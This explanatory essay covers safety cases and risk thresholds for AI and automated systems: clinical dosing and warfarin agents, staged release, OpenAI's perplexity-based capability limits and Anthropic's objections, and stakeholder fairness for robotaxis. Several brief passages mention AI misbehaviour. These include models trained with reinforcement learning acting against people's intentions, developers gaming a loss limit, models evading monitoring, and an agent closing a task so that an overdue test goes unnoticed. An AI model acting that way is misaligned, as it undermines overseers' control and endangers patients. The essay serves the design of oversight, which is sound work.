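The multiplication is valid only if the pharmacist is as likely to catch the assistant's own errors as the planted ones. A pharmacist who knows about the test may check more carefully than usual. If a patient's record contains the wrong weight, the assistant and the pharmacist may both accept a wrong dose, so the planted errors should include some that look correct according to the record.

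## When should a safety threshold change during a system's life?

The hospital in the last example allows its assistant one wrong dose in 10,000. Suppose that two years later the assistant no longer meets the limit, or that the safety case contains a different one. Any of the following could be the reason:

- The limit stayed the same and the system moved against it. The supplier replaced the language model, and wrong doses rose from 0.5 to 3 in 10,000.
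- The hospital started using the assistant in another mode or place, or for other people, so another limit applies. The assistant now sets doses for newborn babies, and the safety case has always allowed only one wrong dose in 100,000 for them.
- The hospital revised the limit. New research showed that overdoses of a common painkiller do more harm than doctors had thought, so the hospital now allows one wrong dose in 50,000.

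If the system has changed, engineers have to repair or restrict it. Using the system for newborns requires evidence about newborns, because a good record with adults is weak evidence that it is safe for them. A revised limit needs a justification, especially if it is looser than the old one.

An owner can pass off one of these changes as another. Suppose the assistant makes most of its errors at night, and the hospital responds by defining a "night mode" with a looser limit. The assistant now meets the limit for every mode, but only because the hospital chose the night limit to fit the errors. A reviewer can check whether the hospital defined the mode before the errors occurred, and whether the reason for the looser limit would still apply if the assistant had made few errors at night.

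### When a patient's condition changes

*Recoverability-Centered Trajectory Governance for Long-Horizon Clinical AI Agents* (Liu and Liu, 2026) proposes a "trajectory safety case" for AI agents that manage a patient's care over weeks or months. Whether the agent is allowed to keep acting alone depends on how that patient's care has gone so far, so it can lose that permission even if it works exactly as it did when it was approved.

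They give an example of acceptable actions adding up to a dangerous situation. A patient takes warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots but can cause bleeding, and needs regular blood tests. A test falls due while the patient is travelling. Under a protocol that a clinician has approved, the agent briefly postpones the test, continues the usual dose, reports that the last result was fine and closes the task. Each step may be defensible, but if closing the task removed the only reminder, nobody may notice that the test never takes place.

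Liu and Liu therefore ask whether there is still time to return the patient's care to a safe course. They call the remaining opportunity the "recovery margin" and divide it into three reserves. The biological reserve covers whether treatment can still work, the operational reserve covers whether staff can reach and help the patient in time, and the epistemic reserve covers whether they have enough reliable information to notice a problem. A large reserve of one kind can't make up for a critical shortage of another. The hospital must treat a missing test result as uncertainty, not as a sign that the patient is well.

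The safety case has four areas of claims:

| Area | What the hospital documents | For the warfarin patient |
|---|---|---|
| Delegation and control | What the agent may do, and when its authority shrinks, ends or needs renewal | It may postpone a test once, within the protocol |
| Records and obligations | Important actions and their effects, uncertainties, unfinished tasks and who owns them | The blood test stays open until a clinician has reviewed the result |
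| Supervision, degradation and rescue | Reviewers, response times, backup, and what keeps running when the agent loses authority | The anticoagulation clinic takes over, or a second service if the clinic doesn't respond |
| Continuing evidence | Stress tests, practice takeovers and monitoring across many patients | Whether overdue tests are more common than among patients whom people manage |

The developer supplies evidence about the model, but the health system owns the safety case, because supervision and rescue depend on local staff.

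#### Cutting back and restoring authority

The agent reaches a "reauthorization boundary" when the recovery margin has shrunk too far, or conditions have changed too much, to justify letting it continue. In the warfarin example, it reaches this boundary when the time left before the test deadline falls within a preset buffer and nobody has confirmed the test. If staff need one day to reach the patient, one to get a blood sample and one to review the result, the buffer must be at least three days. If another patient needs four days to get to a laboratory for the sample, the buffer is six days, and the same agent loses its permission to continue three days sooner.

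A separate program that the agent can't alter detects the condition and blocks the agent from postponing the test again or changing a dose. The agent may still contact the patient, track the test and make recommendations. In a critical situation, the program can suspend all the agent's independent actions at once. If a worrying pattern appears across many patients, the health system can restrict the agent for all of them before anyone has proved the cause.

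Before the agent's authority is restored, a clinician has to review the patient, take responsibility for the unfinished tasks, and confirm that there is enough time and monitoring for the revised plan. The clinician then explicitly renews the agent's permission for a stated scope and period. A better reading on one indicator is not enough to restore authority. The buffer stays fixed throughout, while the patient's position relative to it changes.

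Nobody has tested the scheme on patients, and clinicians would still have to choose and validate the thresholds. Liu and Liu name two results that would count against it. A low recovery margin might predict late escalation or difficult takeovers no better than ordinary measures of severity and performance. The scheme might also fail to reduce these failures compared with existing safeguards, or do so only with too many needless interruptions. Frequent interruptions could also lead clinicians to renew permission out of habit. If reviewers can't keep up, Liu and Liu want the hospital to delegate less or add supervision rather than switch off alarms.

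The problem is harder when a patient lives far from a laboratory. Restricting the agent protects patients who can see a clinician instead, but it may leave others with no care. Liu and Liu say the hospital should compare the agent with the care that is realistically available.

### Releasing a system in stages

A staged release gives a system little exposure at first and more as evidence accumulates. Liu and Liu recommend this for testing their scheme. It would run first in shadow mode, where the agent's decisions don't affect care, and then with limited authority. Researchers would set in advance the criteria for progressing, restricting or suspending.

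The hospital could introduce its dosing function the same way. Suppose it shares the assistant with other hospitals, and together they set 10,000 doses a month.

| Stage | What the assistant does | Evidence needed to enter |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow | Calculates doses, while patients receive the doses their doctors set | Good results on past records |
| Checked | Sets doses, and a pharmacist checks each one | Error rate below 1 in 1,000 (3,000 doses without an error) |
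| Limited | Sets doses alone for stable adults on a few familiar drugs | Error rate below 1 in 10,000 for these patients (30,000 doses without an error) |
| General | Sets doses alone for all adults | The same limit in every group of patients |

The limit on the assistant's own errors can be ten times looser in the checked stage than in the limited stage because a pharmacist checks the doses. If the pharmacist misses at most 3 in 100 errors, no more than 3 in 100,000 doses are wrong when they reach a patient, well within the 1 in 10,000 that the later stages allow. The hospital could also keep the number of injuries low by letting the assistant work unchecked on a few patients, but each of them would face a higher risk than later patients.

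A workable rule for changing stages would be:

- Move up when the whole record shows, with 95% confidence, that the assistant meets the next stage's limit, and engineers have settled the known doubts about that stage.
- Hold when the record supports the current stage but not yet the next one.
- Move back when the record no longer supports the current stage, when an error injures a patient, or when a change to the assistant makes the old record irrelevant. The assistant then has to earn its way up again.

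The hospital should count the whole record. If it instead restarted the count after each error and waited for 3,000 correct doses in a row, an assistant that got exactly 1 dose in 1,000 wrong would pass by luck after about 19,000 doses on average, or two months. When the whole record counts, one error raises the requirement from 3,000 doses to about 4,700, and two errors raise it to about 6,300. The hospital should also decide beforehand how often to check, because each check is another chance to pass by luck.

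The rule is sensitive near the boundary. If the assistant enters the checked stage after exactly 3,000 correct doses and makes an error the next day, its error rate could be as high as 1.6 in 1,000, so it has to go back. If it waited for 6,000 correct doses, it could stay in the checked stage after one early error, but not after two. This sensitivity is acceptable when moving back takes some of a pharmacist's time, but harder to defend when it leaves patients without treatment.

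The hospital can't learn from shadow mode how staff will behave once they rely on the assistant, because nobody acts on the doses. Shadow mode is even less informative about the warfarin agent, because its danger comes from the effects of its earlier actions, and in shadow mode they have none.

Frontier AI developers have also delayed work to improve their safeguards. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reports that Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. A waiting period gives people time to find problems, but unlike the hospital's rule, it doesn't by itself require anyone to show that the system is ready.

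### OpenAI's proposal for evolving limits

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026), chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman call for AI labs to agree on limits to how far superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human ability, may surpass people. These industry-wide limits could rise in steps as safety methods improve and people become more capable. Before passing each limit, a developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards.

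The first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do. Altman and Brockman leave it to society to decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence. They don't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules, as Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

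#### Perplexity

Their suggested yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to each possible next token. For a text of N tokens:

loss = −(1 ÷ N) × the sum of ln(probability given to each token that actually came next)

perplexity = e^loss

The loss is also called log-perplexity, and lower is better. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were always choosing between two equally likely tokens.

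Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argued for this measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, eight days before Altman and Brockman's article. Pachocki thinks surprising new abilities emerge mainly because models get better at prediction. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) quotes a prediction that further transformative abilities will emerge at a log-perplexity of roughly 0.68 to 0.70. The quoted passage doesn't specify which abilities. Pachocki wants developers to agree not to cross a first limit until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to today's monitors of models' written reasoning.

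OpenAI's models are moving quickly towards any limit of this kind. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed OpenAI's figures for its models since GPT-3.5 and found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. Going from 0.70 to 0.68 would take 11 months at the old rate but about seven weeks at the new one, leaving developers far less time to prepare safeguards.

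#### Anthropic's objections

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's own loss curve in reply, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in basing a limit on it.

Loss measures only pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. It misses reinforcement learning, in which the model later learns from feedback on tasks such as writing code. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, lists the scores behind this objection. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but on Anthropic's internal measure of overall ability GPT-4o scores 127 and o1 scores 142.5. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

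Kaplan also thinks that developers could easily game the measure by changing training so that the loss looks worse but the model is just as capable. A limit on pretraining alone would also push labs towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan believes is more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic has evidence that faulty reinforcement learning tasks contributed to recent incidents. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports a related worry that labs could use the waiting time to find better training methods, so the next model might be far more capable at the same loss.

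Comparing labs is difficult too. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models use more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their loss per token. If two models have the same total loss of 700 on a passage, but one reads it as 1,000 tokens and the other as 1,400, their average losses are 0.70 and 0.50. Dividing by the number of characters instead would remove this difference, but the labs would still need a common test text, and OpenAI's test text comes from its private code. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, still finds the scores useful for tracking progress within one family of models.

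Kaplan would also track what finished models can do, how well they can evade monitoring, and how much they speed up AI research. Pachocki's proposal already allowed for "other measurements", so the two positions are closer than they first appear. If a model had to stay within every limit, a limit on what finished models can do could catch one like o3 that a limit on loss would miss.

The education writer Stephen Downes (2026), in a commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, is more dismissive and thinks the proposal amounts to having no limits. That is a fair complaint about the version Altman and Brockman published, which sets no limit that a lab could break. Pachocki's idea of a milestone could still restrain a developer if the labs define it precisely enough that a developer could fail to reach it.

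### Loosening the limit to fit the system

The pump maker's safety case allowed its chat assistant to recommend a dose at most 2 times in 2,000 test questions, and the new model did so 6 times. The maker could make the new model pass by raising the limit to 8. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that AI developers are weakening safety thresholds on a much larger scale, and that the consequences are most serious in military systems.

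Their argument begins with Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who pioneered risk analysis during the Cold War. Starr held that in a democracy, technical experts should estimate risks and leave society's decision-makers to choose which to accept. For nuclear power, he recommended an upper limit of about one death per 10,000 people a year, similar to risks people already accept in daily life. The proposed design target was at least a thousand times lower.

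No public body has settled on comparable limits for AI. Khlaaf and Myers West say that developers and AI safety organisations have filled the gap themselves, citing an arms race with China and speculative existential risks to justify faster adoption. They also accuse these groups of loosening terms such as "safety case" and "red-teaming" (searching for weaknesses by attacking a system), so that a system can seem to meet established standards when it doesn't. They call the result a self-fulfilling prophecy, because a country that rushes unreliable AI into its defences to stay ahead gives its rivals weaknesses to exploit. Civilian systems may suffer too, because military safety standards often influence civilian ones.

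An owner can also loosen a limit by changing what the system is compared with. Khlaaf and Myers West reject average human performance as a safety threshold because AI fails in different and less predictable ways than people do. Suppose doctors get 1 dose in 500 wrong. If the hospital replaced its limit of 1 in 10,000 with "no worse than a doctor", it would allow twenty times as many errors. The hospital could argue that an assistant with an error rate of 1 in 1,000 would still halve the number of wrong doses. This is a serious argument if doctors would otherwise set the same doses, and if the assistant's errors are no more harmful and no harder to catch than theirs.

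Starr's division of labour is a better guide to who should choose a limit than to what the limit should be. Starr's figures were for power stations and don't apply directly to a general-purpose chatbot. A legislature might also accept more risk from a technology with large benefits. But the developer stands to gain from a loose limit, and the people who would bear the risk have had little say in setting it.

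### Three precautions

The owner can declare each limit before seeing the results. The definition of a failure must also be fixed in advance, as Denney and Pai insisted for their taxiing aircraft. Liu and Liu require that the agent itself be unable to change its thresholds or permissions. A limit declared in advance can still be lenient, as can the weights in a score.

A stronger precaution is to let the owner tighten a limit at any time but require outside approval to loosen it. This could discourage an owner from tightening on early evidence, for fear of being unable to go back. A temporary tightening, with an end date agreed at the start, would avoid that. The outside approver also needs access to the data and the power to refuse. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to give embedded outside evaluators access comparable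 to that of the company's internal risk teams. The evaluators would verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor key measurements. This would help them notice a loosened limit, but none of those tasks gives them the power to block the change.

The owner can also publish a record of changes. Each entry should give the old and new limits, the reason for the change, who approved it, and how the system performs against both limits. A system that fails the old limit but passes the new one should be examined more closely. Publication can bring scrutiny quickly, as when Cotra and Denain's analysis appeared two days after OpenAI released its figures. One drawback, which Pachocki acknowledges, is that competitors can see from the figures where OpenAI stands. A military may be unable to publish its limits, but it could show the record to a legislative committee instead.

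Declaring limits and keeping public records takes little effort, but these measures can't stop an owner who is willing to loosen a limit openly. Outside approval is worth the delay when the potential harm is severe.

### The case against fixed thresholds

Making limits hard to change also has drawbacks, because people usually set the first ones when they know least. In the power-grid example, the threshold on a model's abilities was set on the assumption that there were five hostile groups. If analysts later find fifty, keeping that threshold means accepting ten times the intended risk. A limit can also turn out to be too strict. If pharmacists catch more errors than the hospital assumed, the hospital may be needlessly withholding a useful assistant from patients.

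A fixed limit can also become looser in practice. The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ training operations does not change as training becomes more efficient, so a model below it can do more each year. As reinforcement learning improved, a fixed limit on loss would weaken in the same way.

An owner can handle much of this by keeping the limit on harm fixed and adjusting the limits on indirect measures of harm as the evidence changes. Suppose the hospital keeps its limit of one wrong dose in 10,000 reaching a patient, and uses it to calculate the limit on the assistant's own errors. If pharmacists miss 3 in 100 errors, the assistant may get at most 1 dose in 300 wrong. If new data show that they miss only 1 in 100, the assistant's limit can rise to 1 in 100, and if they miss 6 in 100, it must fall to 1 in 600. Outsiders can check both revisions if the hospital publishes the calculation. Better data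 can also inform a change to the limit on harm itself, but someone still has to decide how much risk patients should bear.

A reviewer can also check whether past revisions tightened or loosened the limit. New knowledge should sometimes make a limit stricter, so a long series of changes that only loosen it suggests that the owner is adjusting the limit to suit the system.

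## Whose concerns should a safety case answer, and what if they conflict?

The people who rely on a safety case make different decisions, and some bear far more of the risk than others. Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) wrote *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* for a wide audience, including the regulators who sign off safety cases, managers, lawyers and members of the public whose safety is at stake. The table shows what six groups might need from the safety case for a driverless taxi service.

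| Who | Decision they face | What they need from the safety case |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Whether to release new software | Which claims the new software puts in doubt |
| Operator | Which streets to serve, and in what weather | The conditions the argument covers, and what staff must do when a car gets stuck |
| Regulator | Whether to permit the service | An argument it can check, including the evidence against it |
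| User (passenger) | Whether to get in | The risk of a trip compared with a bus or an ordinary taxi |
| Bystander (pedestrian) | None, because the cars are on the street anyway | The risk to pedestrians, counted separately from the risk to passengers |
| Affected community (neighbourhood) | Whether to support or oppose the service | Where the company tests its cars, and how often stopped cars block fire engines |

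The same evidence can satisfy one of these groups but not another. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, imagine a fleet of robotaxis that get hit from behind twice as often as human drivers would, though the driver behind is blamed every time. One common cause is that the computer brakes hard for no reason the driver behind can see.

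Suppose the fleet has 40 such crashes over a distance in which human drivers would have had 20. The company's lawyers can truthfully report that the robotaxis caused none of them, but a passenger with a neck injury will care more that there were twice as many as with human drivers. Koopman and Widen therefore want the safety case to compare both at-fault crashes and all crashes with the human record. They would let a company call a crash someone else's fault only if the company's own share of the blame was negligible, perhaps less than a few percent.

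### Six criteria for a safe enough vehicle

The car industry usually argues that self-driving cars should be allowed on the road if they reduce the total number of deaths. Koopman, an engineer, and Widen, a legal scholar, accept this as a necessary condition but think it is far from sufficient. They want an automated vehicle to meet six criteria at once:

1. The vehicle does no more harm overall than human drivers would in similar cars and conditions. Engineers call this a "positive risk balance".
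2. It does not shift risk onto vulnerable or disadvantaged groups.
3. It almost never drives in a way that would count as negligent in a person, and it drives defensively enough to cope with other people's mistakes.
4. The manufacturer follows the industry's own safety standards.
5. Each of the vehicle's behaviours is free of unreasonable risk, or its risk is as low as reasonably practicable, however good the overall record is.
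6. The manufacturer deals with ethical questions, such as openness about crashes and who is accountable for them.

Even the overall comparison with human drivers is hard to make. In Pennsylvania, the death rate per mile is about five times as high on the most dangerous type of road as on the safest, so a fleet could look much safer than the average driver just by staying on safer roads. Deaths are also rare, at about one per 74 million miles for American drivers, so by the 3/n rule a fleet would need about 220 million miles without a death to show that it is no worse. When Koopman and Widen wrote, robotaxi companies were each claiming perhaps one to three million miles. Fleets have grown since then, but a software update can restart the count.

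A good overall figure can also hide a bad computer driver. Suppose a group of old cars has 100 crashes a year, and automatic emergency braking would reduce that to 70. The manufacturer then adds a computer driver that raises the number to 90. The new cars are 10% safer than the old ones, but they would be safer still if people drove them. Koopman and Widen call this a "risk subsidy", because the safety gained from the brakes offsets the extra risk from the computer driver.

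The negligence criterion comes from the way courts treat people. A driver who runs a red light while drunk is guilty even after 40 years with a clean record. By the same reasoning, a company can't excuse a robotaxi that runs a red light by pointing to the lives the rest of the fleet has saved.

The ethical criterion includes what happens to the people nearest the machine. In 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Investigators found that the test driver wasn't paying attention and that Uber's self-driving unit had serious weaknesses in its safety culture. The driver received supervised probation after a plea deal, while the company faced no criminal charges. Koopman and Widen call a person who takes the blame for a system's failures in this way a "moral crumple zone". A safety case that relies on a human to catch the computer's mistakes should therefore include evidence that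 a person in that position can realistically do so.

### Fewer deaths, but more pedestrian deaths

Koopman and Widen quote the researcher Goodall, who suggests that an automated vehicle may be unacceptable if it kills 1,000 fewer people in cars but 100 more pedestrians. The table applies those numbers to an invented country with 3,600 road deaths a year.

| Deaths per year | Human drivers | Automated vehicles | Change |
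|---|---|---|---|
| People in cars | 3,000 | 2,000 | −33% |
| Pedestrians | 600 | 700 | +17% |
| Total | 3,600 | 2,700 | −25% |

Whether pedestrians have a complaint depends partly on whether they also travel by car. If the country has 60 million people who all do about the same amount of walking and driving as each other, each person's risk of dying on the road falls from 60 to 45 in a million per year, and everyone is better off. But people who never travel by car get the extra risk and none of the benefit, and they are more likely to be too poor, old or ill to drive.

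The case for accepting the vehicles anyway is that refusing them would mean 900 more deaths a year, and the people who would die in cars matter as much as the pedestrians. This would be hard to answer if the country could only choose between the two columns, but it usually has other options. For example, if the vehicles drove more slowly near schools and shops, pedestrian deaths might fall back to 600, and the country could keep all or most of the benefit for people in cars. The pedestrians' objection is therefore strongest when the manufacturer could remove the extra risk at a reasonable cost. Koopman and Widen admit that a strict rule against shifting risk could lose some of the technology's safety benefit, but they expect the public to demand one.

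A 2020 report for the European Commission, which Koopman and Widen discuss, recommends that no category of road user should face a higher risk than before, even if total harm falls. It also suggests that automated vehicles should adapt their driving to reduce existing inequalities in risk, in which case leaving pedestrian deaths at 600 might not be enough.

A shift in risk can be hard to notice locally. A national rise from 600 to 700 pedestrian deaths a year is far too large to be chance, but in a city that normally has six, a seventh could easily be chance. To detect the shift, the city would need a leading indicator, such as how often cars brake late for people on a crossing.

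A company that releases an immature system to learn from its mistakes exposes today's road users to extra danger for the benefit of future ones. Koopman and Widen call this ethically controversial, partly because the benefit might never arrive.

### The BIG argument

Habli and colleagues at the University of York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy designed the BIG argument to bring together the ethical, social and technical parts of a safety case. BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded.

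A balanced argument weighs safety against other things that matter to the people affected, such as privacy, fairness and control over their own lives. A city could make driverless taxis safer by fencing off every pavement, but residents could no longer cross the street where they like. Habli and colleagues want developers to discuss such trade-offs with the people affected or their representatives, such as a regulator.

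An integrated argument connects technical claims to claims about people. The paper's example is an AI system that recommends treatments for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in intensive care. One risk is that it recommends a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, for a patient whose blood pressure is already high. Doctors need to know that the hospital has controlled this risk. The support for that claim is partly technical, because engineers penalise the model during training whenever it makes such a recommendation. If doctors later discover that the drug is also dangerous for another group of patients, the engineers can follow the link from the clinical claim to the penalty, change the penalty and retrain the model.

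A grounded argument ties the evidence about the AI model to ordinary safety engineering, which starts from hazards. If the sepsis model agrees with expert doctors in 99% of test cases, that figure is of little use until someone checks whether the other 1% includes dangerous recommendations.

The full argument has four parts, which cover the ethics of using the system, the whole system around the AI model (including human oversight), models trained for one purpose, and general-purpose models. Habli and colleagues think safety cases for frontier AI have focused almost exclusively on large-scale dangers from a model's capabilities, without considering where people will use it. They call that work essential, but point out that a model doesn't cause harm alone. Its knowledge of biology, for example, becomes dangerous when someone has both the intention to misuse it and the necessary resources.

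#### Benefits, harms, autonomy and fairness as claims

The ethical part builds on an earlier template. Porter, Habli and colleagues (2022), in *A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems*, start from the claim that the use of a system will be ethically acceptable for its intended purpose and context. They support it with a claim about fairness, which in turn rests on three others:

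- The system benefits the groups that the developer says it will benefit.
- The developer has managed the risks of unjustified harm, including psychological harm, discrimination and loss of privacy.
- The system does not unduly limit people's control over their own lives.

The developer records the benefits, remaining risks and limits on autonomy for each group. The fairness claim is that these are distributed equitably across all the groups. Claims about transparency support the whole argument, because nobody can judge the distribution without information about the system and the decisions behind it.

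Porter and colleagues illustrate the template with an imaginary robotaxi service that carries passengers from a city's main railway station to places within an area five miles wide. The benefits in the table follow their example, and the other entries are illustrative.

| Group | Benefit | Remaining risk | Limit on autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passengers | Easier and perhaps cheaper travel | Injury in a crash | They may be unable to take over from the computer |
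| Pedestrians and residents | Safer streets and cleaner air | Injury in a crash | Cameras film them without asking |
| Workers | Income | Blame for faults they can't prevent | They may lack the authority to stop an unsafe car |
| Manufacturer and operator | Profit | Financial loss | Little or none |

If this service had the same effect as the vehicles that killed 100 more pedestrians, the claim of safer streets would be false for pedestrians. They would face more risk in return for cleaner air, while passengers and companies received most of the benefit. The fairness claim would be hard to defend even though total deaths had fallen.

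Porter and colleagues consider a system ethically acceptable if the people affected "could not reasonably reject the decision to deploy it". Not everyone has to approve, because only reasonable objections count. A group could reasonably object, for example, if it bore a serious risk for little benefit when a safer design was available.

This helps people compare objections, but no measurement can settle whether an objection is reasonable. A developer that applies the test without outside help will probably find few good reasons to reject its own product. Porter and colleagues intend the affected groups to help fill in the template and check the result. Their robotaxi case is hypothetical, and they leave trials on real systems for later work.

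### What expert workshops concluded

More than 45 experts met in San Francisco in November 2024 for the Columbia Convening on AI Openness and Safety. Its report, *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025), concluded, as Kelly had, that nobody can establish that a system is safe without specifying what it is for. Risk thresholds therefore have to reflect the harms in each field. For instance, the kinds and amounts of harm that are acceptable in education would be very different from those in healthcare.

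The participants also thought that developers shouldn't decide alone which harms count. François and colleagues use cars to show how much depends on that decision. A safety standard can focus on the driver, or it can also cover small children, disabled passengers and pedestrians. Buyers may like large cars that increase the danger to everyone else on the road. Technical tests can't settle whether a car's air pollution is a safety matter.

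They criticise AI safety discussions for paying too much attention to the people who use a system and too little to those affected by its decisions. Someone whose welfare application goes through an algorithm may never see the software. Interviews with the caseworkers who use it could miss that person's main concern, such as how to challenge a mistake.

*Proceedings of the 4th International Workshop on Autonomous Systems Safety* (Correa-Jullian, Grimstad and colleagues, 2023) summarises a 2023 meeting in Southampton where 39 participants discussed safety cases. They called for more discussion of how much risk society will tolerate, especially from systems that affect large numbers of people. They also warned that regulators may lack the expertise to judge the safety cases they receive. One suggestion was to use public hearings more widely, as some American regulators do, so that interested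 parties can present their own experts and evidence.

The following year's meeting in Kraków raised the question of who should decide what risk is acceptable. Morozov, Grimstad and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving Perspective of Safety, Reliability, and Security of Autonomous Systems*, list public opinion, expert judgement, political considerations and the views of people who deal directly with the system as possible guides. They note that an astronaut and a safety officer may judge the same risk very differently because of their training and experience. They don't choose between these four guides, but they want safety demonstrations to address both technical compliance and public concerns about fairness and accountability.

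Relying only on people who deal directly with a system would be risky if it left out people who are exposed to the system without having chosen to be. For example, a robotaxi's passengers have accepted its risks in a way that nearby pedestrians have not.

Attendees at all three meetings supported wider participation but did not test whether it makes systems safer. They were specialists, and the autonomous systems workshops were by invitation only. Their conclusions are good evidence of what professionals think is missing from safety cases, but weaker evidence of what bus passengers or hospital patients would ask for.

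### Four ways to handle disagreement

#### Separate claims for separate groups

An owner can make a separate claim for each group, so a good average can't hide a bad result for a few people. Suppose several hospitals share the drug-dosing assistant. It has set 100,000 doses and got 4 wrong, which is enough to show with 95% confidence that it meets its limit of 1 error in 10,000. But all four errors affected patients with kidney disease, who received only 2,000 of the doses. Their error rate is 1 in 500, twenty times the limit. If errors were equally likely for everyone, the chance of all four affecting this group would be about one in six million.

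A separate claim for kidney patients would have revealed the problem, but supporting it requires 30,000 error-free doses among those patients alone. At 200 doses a month, that would take more than 12 years. In the meantime, the hospitals would need another safeguard, such as a pharmacist who checks every dose for these patients.

Checking many groups causes more false alarms, as checking every week does. The hospitals should therefore choose the groups in advance, starting with those that may be at greater risk for medical or social reasons.

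#### Limits that no gain can offset

Separate claims show who is worse off, but an owner could still decide that the benefit to everyone else justifies this. A limit on how much worse off anyone can be, regardless of gains elsewhere, prevents that decision. An overriding threshold on wrong doses works the same way, because good letters can't compensate for exceeding it.

Koopman and Widen give an example of a rule for crashes that a car can no longer avoid. The car may manoeuvre to reduce the harm, but it may not endanger anyone who was not already in danger. It would have to hit a tree rather than swerve into a pedestrian, even if several passengers might be badly hurt. The rule will sometimes lead to more injuries in total, and Koopman and Widen don't present it as the best possible one, but engineers can implement it and it protects people who never chose to ride in the car.

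Such limits work best when there are few of them. If every group could set one, a change that helped most people would nearly always breach somebody's limit, and two limits might conflict. The risk of serious injury is a good reason to set an absolute limit, but the risk of a slightly longer wait for a taxi is not.

#### An opposing risk case

A risk case argues that a system is unsafe. Correa-Jullian and colleagues call it a "negative safety case" and suggest that a third party could present one alongside the developer's safety case. It is meant to counter confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes.

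A developer that searches for defeaters still decides which doubts to pursue and when it has answered them, whereas someone who writes a risk case has no stake in the system being judged safe. For the dosing assistant, a kidney patients' association could argue that the hospitals have combined groups with very different risks. The hospitals would then have to answer with evidence about kidney patients, not just repeat the overall error rate.

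The association would need access to the data, and money to pay someone to analyse it. Without access, its risk case would consist mostly of suspicions. An author who sets out to prove a system is dangerous can also be as biased as one who sets out to prove it is safe. A reader should judge both cases by their evidence, and a long list of imaginable accidents shouldn't count for more than a few likely ones.

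#### A named body that decides

None of these methods settles a disagreement when both sides are reasonable. Someone has to decide whether 900 fewer deaths justify the extra risk to pedestrians, or whether the kidney patients should go back to doses set by doctors. The safety case should name the person or body that makes this decision, which might be a regulator, an elected council or a hospital committee.

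The body needs enough independence to refuse and enough expertise to understand the arguments. It should also publish its reasons, so the losing side can see whether it considered their evidence. An elected council has more right than an engineer to decide how a city shares out risk, but it may need engineers to explain the risks. Hearings give both groups a role, although people with time, money and confidence are more likely to turn up.

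The four methods work better together. For the kidney patients, a separate claim would show the higher error rate, and a risk case would test the hospitals' explanation. A limit on serious harm would stop the assistant from dosing these patients on its own while a committee of doctors and patients decided what to do.

### Does wide participation take too long?

One objection is that a safety case that has to answer everyone will become slow and unwieldy. Six groups with separate claims about benefit, harm and autonomy produce 18 claims, not counting fairness. A living safety case may also change every month, and no city can hold a public hearing for every software update. Delay can also lead to deaths. If automated vehicles would prevent 900 deaths a year without putting anyone at greater risk, each month of unnecessary consultation would result in 75 avoidable deaths.

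Porter and colleagues' template is a partial answer. It fixes the main structure of the argument in advance, so the affected groups can concentrate on the particular system instead of starting each discussion by deciding what an ethical argument should contain. The groups may revise the template if it doesn't suit the case. Porter and colleagues warn against treating it as a checklist, since people still have to discuss the trade-offs.

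An owner can also consult people about the limits and the choice of groups, and leave the routine checks to engineers. If kidney patients have agreed to a limit of 1 in 10,000, engineers don't need to ask them about an update that stays within it. But they should ask again if an update shifts risk from one group to another, removes a safeguard or brings in people whom the original discussion didn't cover. For the robotaxis, a faster way of finding a route wouldn't need a hearing unless it sent more cars past a school.

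Leaving people out can also cause delays. The robotaxi company Cruise had to suspend its service in San Francisco in 2023 after a series of injuries to pedestrians. Earlier consultation could have given pedestrians a way to raise concerns before the service stopped, though it might not have prevented the injuries. Koopman and Widen expect the industry's narrow focus on total deaths to damage public trust.

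The reply is weaker for products whose users and purposes change every few weeks, because the groups who agreed to the limits may no longer be the ones at risk. A company with such a product could restrict new uses until it has consulted the people those uses affect. If it releases the new uses first, it should at least name the groups it hasn't consulted, so that a regulator can see whose risks the safety case leaves out.

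## How do regulators of medical devices, vehicles and defence handle change after approval?

Regulators of medical devices, vehicles and military equipment differ on which changes to an approved product require a new application. A regulator approves a product after examining one version of it for one stated use. If companies never had to apply again, the approval would soon describe a version no longer in use. But if they had to apply for every change, they would leave known faults in place while they waited.

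### Medical devices: approving changes in advance

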